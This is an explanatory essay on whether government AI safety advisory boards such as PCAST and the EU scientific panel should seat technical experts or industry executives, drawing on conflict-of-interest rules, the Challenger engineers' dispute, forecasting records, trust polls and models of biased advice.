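# Technical Experts or Industry Executives on Government AI Safety Advisory Boards

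## AI advisory boards and the people who sit on them

An AI advisory board is a group of outsiders who advise a government on artificial intelligence but cannot make binding decisions. On 15 October 2026 a White House task force agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). President Trump had named the council's first 13 members in March, and almost all of them were current or former chief executives of technology companies. Four months before that request, the European Commission had appointed 60 experts to advise on the EU's AI Act, under rules that barred employees of companies that build AI models.

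Both governments wanted help with much the same subject. The task force asked about cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of AI models. The EU panel covers systemic risks, the classification of models and methods for evaluating them, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The two appointments differ in whom they trust with such questions, and people usually describe this as a choice between technical experts and industry executives. A technical expert is a member the government picks for knowing how AI systems work, how to test them and how they fail, regardless of employer. An industry executive runs, or helps to run, a company that sells or invests in AI. The usual framing is wrong largely because one person can be both.

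### What a board can and cannot do

eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the US rule now in force, covers any committee, council, panel or similar group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to obtain its advice. The group's name is irrelevant. The rule looks for collective advice from a body with at least some outsiders on it, so a committee made up wholly of federal employees falls outside it. So does a roundtable where each guest speaks individually, or a meeting with a trade association that arrives with its views already formed. An official can therefore listen to a chief executive at length without giving him or her a seat on anything, and someone who objects to executives on boards need not object to hearing from them.

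The statute behind the rule (govinfo text) limits these committees to advice and leaves decisions to federal officials, unless Congress or the president specifically provides otherwise. Their advice can still influence those decisions. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist*, notes that PCAST has no formal decision-making authority, but quotes Deborah Stine, who staffed the council under President Obama, on the "direct access and influence" that membership can bring.

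Unlike an advisory board, a regulator can compel companies to act. In the EU, the regulator for general-purpose models is the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on them. The scientific panel cannot compel anyone, but it can send the Office a "qualified alert" if a simple majority of its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, the alert allows the Commission, through the Office, to demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and request measures. A member who leads one of the panel's tasks can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, if at least a third of the members agree, and the Office may grant or refuse the request. In both cases, officials decide what happens to the company.

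A government testing institute employs staff to run experiments on AI models, and it produces measurements rather than the recommendations a board produces. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department. Testing of the most advanced models in the US relies on a voluntary framework, which the White House finalised in August 2026 and had not released when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Government employees may not be independent either. In a story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), the Associated Press reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing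 its research. Technical staff can come under political as well as commercial pressure, and a rule against company employees addresses only the commercial kind.

A company's ethics board advises the company, and management appoints the members, decides what they see and can close the board at any time. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees protested about one of its members. The federal rule on advisory committees does not apply to such a board, because a private company created it and the government does not control it.

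### Whose view a member gives

Two people with the same job can have different roles on the same advisory board. A member serving in a personal capacity gives their own judgement and speaks for no organisation, while a representative member states the view of a company, an industry or another group.

US law attaches large consequences to this difference. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023) describes the special government employee, a part-time adviser who serves for no more than 130 days in any 365, with or without pay, and who must give his or her own best judgement on behalf of the government. Federal ethics law binds this adviser. It does not bind a representative, whom the government expects to bring a bias, whether that of an industry sector, a labour union or an environmental group. (Some committees also have *ex officio* members, federal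 officials who sit by virtue of their office.)

All members of the EU panel serve in a personal capacity, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) separately requires them to be independent of AI developers, which EU law calls providers. Members may not send a deputy, and their declarations of interest must cover the relevant circumstances of close family.

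| | US special government employee | EU panel member | US representative member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose view the member gives | His or her own | His or her own, with no instructions from anyone | That of a company, industry or other group |
| Declaration of interests | To the agency | To the Commission, which publishes it | None under federal ethics law |
| Review for conflicts of interest | Yes | Yes | No |
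| Job at an AI developer while serving | Possible, subject to conflict rules | Barred | Possible |

The first two columns show that a member who sits in a personal capacity may not be independent. An executive can promise to give only his or her own opinion and still own many shares. The risk in the last column arises when the law creating a committee does not settle a member's status, which leaves agency officials to choose it. If an agency wants an executive's personal judgement but appoints him or her as a representative, it gets that judgement without any check on the interests behind it.

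Governments that take outside advice tend to use the same terms for dealing with those interests. A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that could affect a member's judgement on the matter before the board. It exists even if the member has done nothing wrong and it never changes a vote. Suppose a board is to advise on export controls for AI chips and one member owns shares in a chip company. Disclosure means declaring the shares to the appointing body or to the public. Recusal means withdrawing from the discussion of chips but staying for the rest. A waiver is official permission to take part anyway, which a government might give if nobody else on the board understands chip manufacturing.

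### Three questions in place of one

When the White House named its council, it presented the members as experts, calling them "the Nation's foremost luminaries in science and technology" in a press release quoted in Goldman's *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (2026). There is good evidence that some of them are distinguished engineers. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and Jensen Huang and Lisa Su, who run the chip companies Nvidia and AMD, belong to the National Academy of Engineering, whose members elect new ones for their achievements in engineering (National Academies, *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026). All three also received the National Medal of Science in October (Constantin, *Trump gives Musk, Huang, Su and Brin the National Medal of Science*, 2026), but that is weaker evidence because the administration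 that gave the medals had also picked them for the council.

None of this makes them authorities on how AI models fail. Designing a chip that runs a model is a different skill from finding out whether the model will help someone build a weapon. The same caution applies to John Martinis, a physicist and the only university scientist among the first 13 members. He is a Nobel laureate, and the National Academies put him on their committee on the feasibility of quantum computing, but the October request is not about quantum computing. Counting the professors on a board is a poor way to judge how many of its members understand AI.

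The distinction between experts and executives is also a poor guide to independence. Many professors own shares in technology companies or run their laboratories on company grants. Engineers employed by AI developers fit neither category well, because they have a researcher's knowledge and a stake much like an executive's. US councils used to rely on people close to this type. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, found that earlier presidents' appointees from industry were usually chief technology officers or heads of research, and seldom chief executives.

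It works better to consider separately what each candidate knows, what they stand to gain, and in what role they would serve.

An engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities at an AI developer knows a great deal that a board on biosecurity needs, but her salary and any shares she holds could suffer if the board recommended holding back new models. If she moves to a university and sells the shares, her stake shrinks at once, and her knowledge gradually goes out of date because she no longer sees models before their release. If she stays and the company sends her to the board as its representative, her knowledge and stake stay the same, but the other members should now treat what she says as the company's position and can discount it accordingly.

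Taking the questions one at a time also makes it easier to see how to fix each problem. If nobody on a board understands model testing, the government can add a member or call a witness. A financial stake calls for disclosure, recusal or a different candidate, however expert the person is. Confusion about the role is the easiest problem to fix, since the appointing body can settle it in the letter of appointment. The second question should also cover interests other than money, since a researcher whose reputation rests on a particular theory of AI risk has something to gain if the board endorses it.

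US law treats the viewpoints and expertise of advisory committee members as separate considerations, and ethics law covers what they stand to gain. The statute on federal advisory committees requires membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and in terms of the committee's functions. The federal rule adds that committees needing technical expertise should include people with demonstrated qualifications or experience. A board whose members hold different views could satisfy the balance requirement even if they all owned shares in the same companies.

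### The case for each side

The argument for technical experts from outside the industry is that a safety board has to answer factual questions, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and the answers do not depend on the developer's financial interests. Answering them takes people who know how to test the model, and the public has more reason to believe those people if they lose nothing by reporting bad news. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants impartial experts to lead a government working group on testing before release, and it compares such testing with the oversight of aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. In a statement that Rock-Torcivia quotes, Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, said that nearly every PCAST member has "a direct financial stake in the policies" on which the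 council advises. Her further charge that the members lack scientific credentials is too sweeping for a group with three members of the National Academy of Engineering and a Nobel laureate, but her objection about money does not depend on it.

Chief executives know things that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as what their company plans to release next year, how much computing power it is buying and which proposed rules its engineers could follow without stopping work. They can also make commitments on the company's behalf, which a professor cannot do. This authority matters more when a government plans to act through agreements, and such a government will want the people who sign them on its advisory boards. In September 2026 the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" together with an industry accord, and the vice president praised the administration's preference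 for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The strength of the argument depends on the board's task. According to Taylor, David Sacks, one of PCAST's two chairs, said in March that the council would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. Chief executives are a natural choice for that task, since their companies' success is much of what the government is trying to achieve. In October the council was also asked to evaluate the risks of a technology that several of its members sell. Their knowledge was just as relevant to this task, but their interests conflicted with it.

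Much of the disagreement is about whether a government can learn what executives know without giving them seats. The EU's arrangements are based on the assumption that it largely can. If at least three members of the scientific panel ask, its chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with companies and other interested parties, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what resulted. The Commission also appointed a separate Advisory Forum, with members from industry, academia and civil society. Someone who favours seating executives could reply that a witness answers only the questions asked, whereas a member who attends a year of meetings can correct a mistaken assumption before a report is based on it. That is a fair point, though attending those meetings also gives the member many more chances to influence the board.

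Regulatory capture is the process by which public bodies come to serve the industry they oversee. It can happen without bribery, and even when everyone acts in good faith, because officials who depend on companies for information, specialist staff and perhaps their own next jobs can come to see a problem as the companies do. Capture happens to an institution and so differs from a conflict of interest, which belongs to a person. Either can occur without the other. Officials who ignore a board's reports are not captured by it, even if every member owns shares in the industry, and an agency can come to serve an industry that has no seat on any board.

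In the United States, the worry so far has been that companies are shaping the rules before there is a regulator to apply them, which is not strictly capture. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols in an unregulated market. Advisory boards are an obvious place for this to happen, because their members help frame the first rules and the officials they advise may have few specialists to check the advice. ABC News describes the federal division that assesses new AI systems as "tiny".

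## What technical experts and executives each contribute

An agency with few specialists will want an advisory board to answer questions its staff cannot. On AI safety, those questions are likely to be whether a model is dangerous, whether a test is sound, what developments to expect in the next year, what a proposed rule would cost, and whether companies would comply with it. Executives know a good deal about their companies' plans, costs and intentions, but they are a weaker source on danger and testing, which company engineers often understand best.

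### Five questions and who can answer them

Judging whether a model is dangerous involves answering several smaller questions. For example, a chatbot might help someone make a pathogen. A virologist knows which steps defeat amateurs, and therefore which answers would help one. A testing specialist knows how to get those answers from the model, if it can give them, even when it has been trained to refuse. Company engineers can do this too, usually more effectively, because they work with the model before its release and with versions that lack the usual refusals. Outsiders often cannot get that access. Executives mostly know what their staff have told them. Some are exceptions, since researchers founded several AI developers and some still run them, but a person in charge of thousands of employees has little time to run tests.

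Neither technical experts nor executives have special authority on how much danger is acceptable. An expert can put the chance of some harm at one in a thousand, but officials have to decide whether the government should allow that risk.

People who need a test to be passed are badly placed to judge whether it is sound, however skilled they are. The physicist Richard Feynman found an example while serving on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the commission's report, traces how the rules for certifying the shuttle's main engines changed. NASA seems to have started with a rule from civil aviation that an engine could be certified for a given running time only after two sample engines had run for twice that long without a failure. Technicians kept replacing major parts,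 so NASA began to apply the rule to parts instead of whole engines. Inspectors then found cracks in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after 1,375 seconds (adjusted to full power), and NASA set the limit for using such blades at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin. About two-thirds of the sets of blades that ran longer than that in tests had cracks. Aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure, but NASA's officials ended up counting only a blade that broke right through, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

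There was an argument for each of those changes, and an AI board will hear similar ones. For example, a developer might promise to hold back any model that scores above a certain level on a biology test, and then its new model does. One of its engineers says the test exaggerates the danger because the questions are too close to a textbook. That may well be true, but the board should want to hear it from someone who does not need the model released.

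Feynman rated another part of the shuttle programme, the checking of its flight software, very highly. An independent group checked the software as if it were a customer and took an adversarial attitude to the programmers. So independence can come from a person's role as well as from their employer. A company engineer whose task is to find faults may judge a test better than a professor who helped design it.

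People inside AI companies have an advantage in predicting what is coming in the next year. Executives know their company's plans, and engineers may already have used its next model. Outsiders can use published test scores and the trend in them, which are more useful than they might seem.

Engineers and executives can help a board estimate how a rule would affect their company, but they know less about its effects on everyone else. If a proposal would make developers wait 60 days between finishing a model and releasing it, so that outsiders can test it, an engineer can say how much of that time the company would have spent on testing anyway. An executive can say how the delay would affect sales and which projects the company would drop. Neither knows much about the effect on a start-up with ten staff, or on a hospital that gets a better model two months late, so the board also needs to hear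 from an economist or the people affected. Executives also have a reason to overstate the cost. The board can ask them to itemise it, since itemised costs are harder to exaggerate than a single total, and can ask the same question of a rival for which the rule would cost little.

Companies may break a rule because they don't want to follow it or because they can't. For example, a rule might require proof that a model will never give dangerous instructions, which no engineer knows how to supply. Company engineers will usually spot an impossible rule fastest. Executives know best whether the company intends to follow a feasible one, but they can easily state an intention, and it may change with the market or the chief executive. A board predicting compliance should give more weight to how easily someone could detect a breach than to anyone's assurances.

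| Question | Technical expert outside the companies | Company engineer | Industry executive | Whom to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this model dangerous? | Can test it and judge the harm, often without full access | Can test it early and in more depth | Mostly knows what staff report | Outside experts and company engineers together |
| Is this test sound? | Can judge it, unless he or she designed it | Knows how the company ran it, but may need a pass | Seldom knows the detail | An outside expert |
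| What is coming in the next year? | Can extend public trends | May have used unreleased models | Knows plans, budgets and chip orders | A company engineer on abilities, an executive on plans |
| What would this rule cost? | An economist can estimate the cost to everyone else | Knows the hours and the delay | Knows the effect on sales and projects | An executive for the company's costs, an economist for the rest |
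| Will companies comply? | Can check what they did | Knows whether compliance is possible | Knows what the company intends | An executive on intentions, an outside expert on conduct |

### Engineers and managers at NASA

Feynman's appendix opens with a much larger disagreement, about the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew on a flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and management at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

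Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He believed NASA might get below 1 in 100 with great care over parts and inspection, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle had two of these rockets, which roughly doubled the risk. NASA officials answered that the earlier rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

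The later record supports the engineers. The shuttle flew 135 missions before NASA retired it in 2011, and the crew died on two of them, or about 1 in 68.

On the night before Challenger's last launch, managers overruled engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the solid rocket boosters. The engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of each booster, and Thiokol first advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). The overnight forecast was well below freezing. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged this advice in a conference call. Thiokol's staff then broke off to talk among themselves, and a senior executive told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended the launch, although the engineers who had objected most strongly still opposed it.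 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, on 28 January 1986, and all seven people aboard died. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

Lund knew as much about O-rings after the break as before it, but his superior had asked him to do a different job. A government that appoints a gifted engineer who now runs a company should bear in mind that the person may still have the engineering knowledge but not base their recommendations on it.

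The appendix reflects less well on company engineers than the story of that night does. For the main engines alone, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of a failed mission at 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. Management again said 1 in 100,000. Rocketdyne's engineers therefore put the risk at ten times management's figure, but at no more than a hundredth of the independent consultant's. No main engine ever destroyed a shuttle, but that doesn't show Rocketdyne was right, because even at 1 in 100 there was about a one-in-four chance of getting through 135 flights without such a loss. A handful of figures about one engine is thin evidence, and Feynman gathered some of them in informal interviews. Still, the engineers' estimates get more pessimistic with distance from the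 manufacturer, which is a reason to want an outside expert beside a company engineer even when the engineer is candid.

A board that hears from an AI company only through its chief executive runs the same risk as someone who asked only NASA's managers about the shuttle. Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep NASA's funding, or they may have sincerely believed what they said because they and their engineers communicated so badly. Either could apply to AI executives, who have investors to reassure and several layers of staff below them. Sincere error is harder for a board to deal with, because neither disclosure of interests nor questioning the executive will reveal it, though talking to the engineers might.

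The case differs from an AI advisory board in other ways. NASA's managers and engineers worked within one programme, and the managers were responsible for a machine they were about to fly, so the case cannot show how company heads behave on a board advising a government about an industry. It also has very little on outside experts, apart from one consultant. The engineers could draw on thousands of rocket flights, while AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so technical experts have much less to base their own estimates on. NASA's managers also played down the danger, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly warned about AI. An executive can gain from making the technology look powerful, even frighteningly so, and the shuttle case provides no evidence about that bias.

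### Who foresaw the pace of AI

Company leaders have predicted the pace of AI progress better than most outsiders. The writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

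Much of his evidence comes from LEAP, a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. Experts, superforecasters and members of the public on the panel predict the same measurable quantities, and he compared their forecasts with the outcomes.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, more bullish than most: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
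| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd, well above all three groups' averages: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
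| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". That is only one good forecast by one former executive, but the survey is strong evidence that publishing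 AI research does not make someone good at predicting where AI will be in two years.

Company leaders tend to make their predictions in speeches and interviews, where they are harder to score. Todd's rule of thumb is that anyone who allowed six to 18 months for what the leaders expected in six would have done pretty well. At the far end of that range, things took three times as long as the leaders had said. An error of that size hardly matters for a law meant to last ten years, but it matters a great deal if the board is advising on whether to open a testing laboratory this spring.

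Company leaders look worse under a stricter method. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned tracker of prominent predictions, marks each one as a hit or a miss at its deadline. By September it had settled five, with one hit. Three of the misses were predictions by company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk on AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fourth miss was AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are limited evidence. The two methods also conflict less than they appear to, because Todd's rule gives credit for a prediction that comes true late and the tracker does not.

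Some outsiders have predicted faster AI progress than has occurred. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of rapid progress by a small group that includes Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and by July they put it nearer 75%. That error is well within the allowance Todd makes for company leaders. Their revenue prediction was too low. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The outsiders and the company leaders predicted different things, so these results don't show that the two groups are equally accurate, but a board can probably get a useful forecast without giving a chief executive a seat.

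A board may not need a gifted forecaster. Todd traces many of his own errors to early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster trend in AI progress since 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued. He had also misread benchmark scores, which tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A technical expert could explain both points to a board in ten minutes.

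Predicting what AI will be able to do and judging how dangerous it will be are different skills. Someone could accurately predict a model's FrontierMath score without knowing whether the model would help a terrorist. Capability forecasters can check their predictions often, since a new model is released and tested every few weeks. Catastrophes are rare, so forecasts of them get little feedback, and their likelihood also depends on safeguards, who gets hold of a model and what they want to do with it.

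The leaders' success may also have a less flattering explanation, which is that a chief executive who is raising money has a reason to predict rapid progress whether or not it is coming, and over these 18 months it came. The same confidence in the product made NASA's managers badly wrong about whether the machine would fail. A bias toward expecting the technology to work is useful for forecasting capability in a boom but terrible for a safety review.

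The best evidence on whether skill at near-term forecasting goes with good judgment about long-term risk comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, including long-term risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions resolved by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. A government therefore could not have used short-term records to find the right view of the long-term danger, whether it was choosing among superforecasters,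 AI researchers or chief executives.

The tournament's results support having several forecasters. The median of everyone's predictions was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, a large gain. However, the institute found no evidence that the median was more accurate than extending existing trends.

### Commitments and access to senior officials

Besides knowledge, executives bring the power to commit their companies. If a chief executive agrees to let government testers see a model before its release, or to delay a launch until the company has fixed a fault, the staff will carry this out. A company engineer who thinks a delay is wise can only recommend it.

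Executives may be able to commit their companies, but an advisory board is an odd place to do it. A member appointed as a special government employee is there to give personal judgement, not to make promises for a company. A representative member can speak for the company, but a remark in a meeting is not a contract, and the next chief executive may not feel bound by it. Competition law also restricts what rivals on the same board may agree between themselves. A government that wants commitments can negotiate them directly, in writing, with a date and a means of checking. It can also do this with companies that have no seat on the board, whose commitments it may need most.

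A more persuasive argument for giving executives a seat is that it might change their minds. An executive who has spent a year hearing testers explain why a test matters may be more willing to order it at their own company. This is plausible, and a government that can't compel companies to run the test might reasonably value it. But the executive could just as easily influence the testers.

Executives can also reach senior officials, which matters because an advisory board has little effect if nobody important reads its reports. The strongest evidence for this argument is the Challenger disaster. The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision to launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. A board of professors unknown to ministers could fail in the same way.

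Managers, however, were the ones who failed to pass that warning up. An executive with direct access to a minister chooses which of the board's findings to mention, and can use the same conversation to ask for lighter regulation or a government contract. Governments can get the benefit of access without this drawback if they decide in advance how findings will be reported, for example by having the board's chair brief a named senior official in person. The chair could then be a scientist with no political connections.

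### Whom the public trusts

Outside experts also make people more likely to believe the board. In November 2026, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked Americans how much confidence they had in various groups to act in the public's interest. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% had confidence in technology leaders and ranks them below the other groups. However, *One in three Americans has confidence in tech company leaders, Pew finds* (2026), by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, gives fuller results that put elected officials at 32% and business leaders at 38%. The margin of error on the question about technology leaders was 2.6 points, so they and elected officials are effectively level. Only 4% of respondents had a great deal of confidence in technology leaders, and 22% had none. Politicians who appoint famous executives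 to gain credibility would be relying on people whom the public trusts no more than it trusts politicians.

The public has much more confidence in scientists. In a separate Pew survey, 77% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in them, compared with 76% a year earlier (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans' confidence in scientists*). The figure was 87% in April 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so a government cannot assume this trust will last. Confidence also differs by party, at 90% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. Republicans have had more trust in the US to regulate AI, with 54% having at least some, compared with 36% of Democrats, in a March 2025 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026). A board of scientists advising the present administration would therefore appeal to Democrats because of its members and to Republicans because that administration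 appointed them.

Unlike those questions about scientists, the poll in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was about AI. Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked people in October to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate it. Independent experts outside both government and the industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency (33%) and AI companies (21%), while 17% trusted nobody on the list. The experts' lead over the companies is large, but slightly more than half of respondents did not pick the experts even with three choices. Regulating is also a bigger job than advising, and some people who would never let a company make the rules might still accept its advice.

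Other polls have had similar results. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, an opinion article in Time, writes that most American voters do not trust AI companies' leaders to decide in society's interest. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. A far smaller share named independent experts in the Navigator poll. The questions are too different for a strict comparison, but people seem surer that they want independence than about who should provide it.

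AI experts may also be less popular than scientists in general once the public knows their views. In the 2024 Pew survey that The Next Web cites, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. People who say they trust independent experts may be picturing experts who share their worries.

Trust is a poor reason to appoint anyone who cannot answer the board's questions, and it matters more for some answers than others. If a chief executive on a board reports that AI models are dangerous and that the government should delay their release, people have some reason to believe it, because the advice would cost the company money. Far fewer people will believe the same executive who reports that the models are safe, so a government needs outside experts most when the board reaches that conclusion.

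## How much bias inside knowledge can outweigh

A government can discount the advice of an executive who it knows wants weak rules. The executive will expect that and may exaggerate to make up for it, which gives the government reason to discount further. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out where this stops when a well-informed adviser has a stake in a decision that someone else makes. Their answer lets a government compare an insider who knows everything and wants something with an outsider who knows less and wants nothing. (Their proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired, but the theorem was correct.)

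### One adviser with a known bias

Suppose the danger from a new AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The government wants its response to match the danger, from doing nothing at 0 to a ban at 1. An executive knows the number, but she wants a response weaker than the government's ideal by a fixed amount, b, the size of her bias. If b is 0.1 and the danger is 0.7, she wants a response of 0.6.

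The government cannot trust an exact figure from her. With b at 0.1, she wants a response 0.1 below the true risk. If the true risk were 0.7 and the government took her figures at face value, she would say 0.6. If it added 0.1 to correct for that, she would say 0.5. The government can believe her about broad categories, because naming the wrong one would move the response further than she wants. In this case, she can credibly say only whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The government responds with the midpoint of the range she names, which is 0.85 for "above" and 0.35 for "below". If the true risk is 0.75, she wants a response of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so she truthfully says "above".

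A smaller bias allows more categories. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the formulas. The number of categories, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1. The government's average squared error is then

1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3

The first term is the error that would remain with N categories of equal width, and the second is the error added because bias makes the widths unequal. Without advice, the government would always respond with 0.5, and its average squared error would be 1/12, or about 0.083. When b is 0.1, there are two categories and the error is about 0.031, so the advice reduces the error by 63%. When b is 0.05, there are three categories and the reduction is 81%. When b is 0.2, there are still two categories, but their widths are so unequal that the reduction is only 27%. When b is 0.25 or more, the executive can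 convey nothing.

An unbiased outsider whose advice removes 63% of the government's squared error is therefore as useful as a perfectly informed insider with a bias of 0.1. Either adviser lowers the government's typical error from 0.29 to 0.18, which is a smaller proportional drop than 63%. To match an insider with a bias of 0.2, the outsider needs to remove just over a quarter of the squared error.

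The government learns more from the executive's warnings than from her reassurances. If she says "above 0.7", the risk is between 0.7 and 1, while "below 0.7" means it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.7. People who would believe an executive about danger but not about safety are reasoning much as the government does here.

All these figures are best cases, because there is always another stable outcome in which the adviser talks at random and the government ignores her, and neither can escape it alone. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes this as a risk of advice but not of delegation. A neutral go-between, who hears the executive in private and passes on a recommendation, can help, but only slightly when the bias is modest. By Jain and Roy's formula, the best possible go-between raises the share removed from 63% to 64% at a bias of 0.1, and from nothing to 25% at a bias of 0.25.

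### A second adviser

A government may not be able to get round the problem by asking several executives. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) studies two advisers who both know the true state of affairs and speak in turn, each hearing the other. When both are biased in the same direction, the government does best to listen only to the less biased one.

In the main example, the first adviser has a bias of 0.025 and would alone remove 90% of the uncertainty, while the second has a bias of 0.11 and would alone remove 60%. If both influence the decision, together they can remove at most about 70%. Acting on the higher of two executives' risk reports would not reliably keep them honest. Neither could gain by understating the risk alone, but if the first lowers her figure slightly, the second would rather go along with it than contradict her, because he also wants a weaker response.

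Real executives know different things, and the head of a chip maker can add facts that the head of an AI developer lacks. But the result undermines the idea that agreement among executives is evidence in itself. Ten executives who give the same reassurance may be no more credible than the least biased of them would be alone.

Opposed biases work much better. Suppose an executive speaks first, followed by a critic who also knows the true risk but wants a response 0.1 stronger than the government's ideal. The government adopts the executive's figure unless the critic asks for a response at least 0.2 higher. If the true risk is 0.5 and the executive says so, the critic would like 0.6. He can accept 0.5 or demand at least 0.7, which is no closer to what he wants, so he accepts. If the executive says 0.4 instead, the critic can demand 0.6 and get it. The executive would therefore have done better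 to tell the truth, because understating the risk raises the response from 0.5 to 0.6.

This fails only when the true risk is above 0.8, because the critic would have to demand more than the scale allows. In every other case the government learns the exact risk, and overall the pair remove more than 99% of the uncertainty. Even a critic with a bias of 0.25, who would convey nothing on his own, raises the total to about 88%. The executive's bias can be any size, but adding the critic is useless if his bias reaches half the scale. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal everything.

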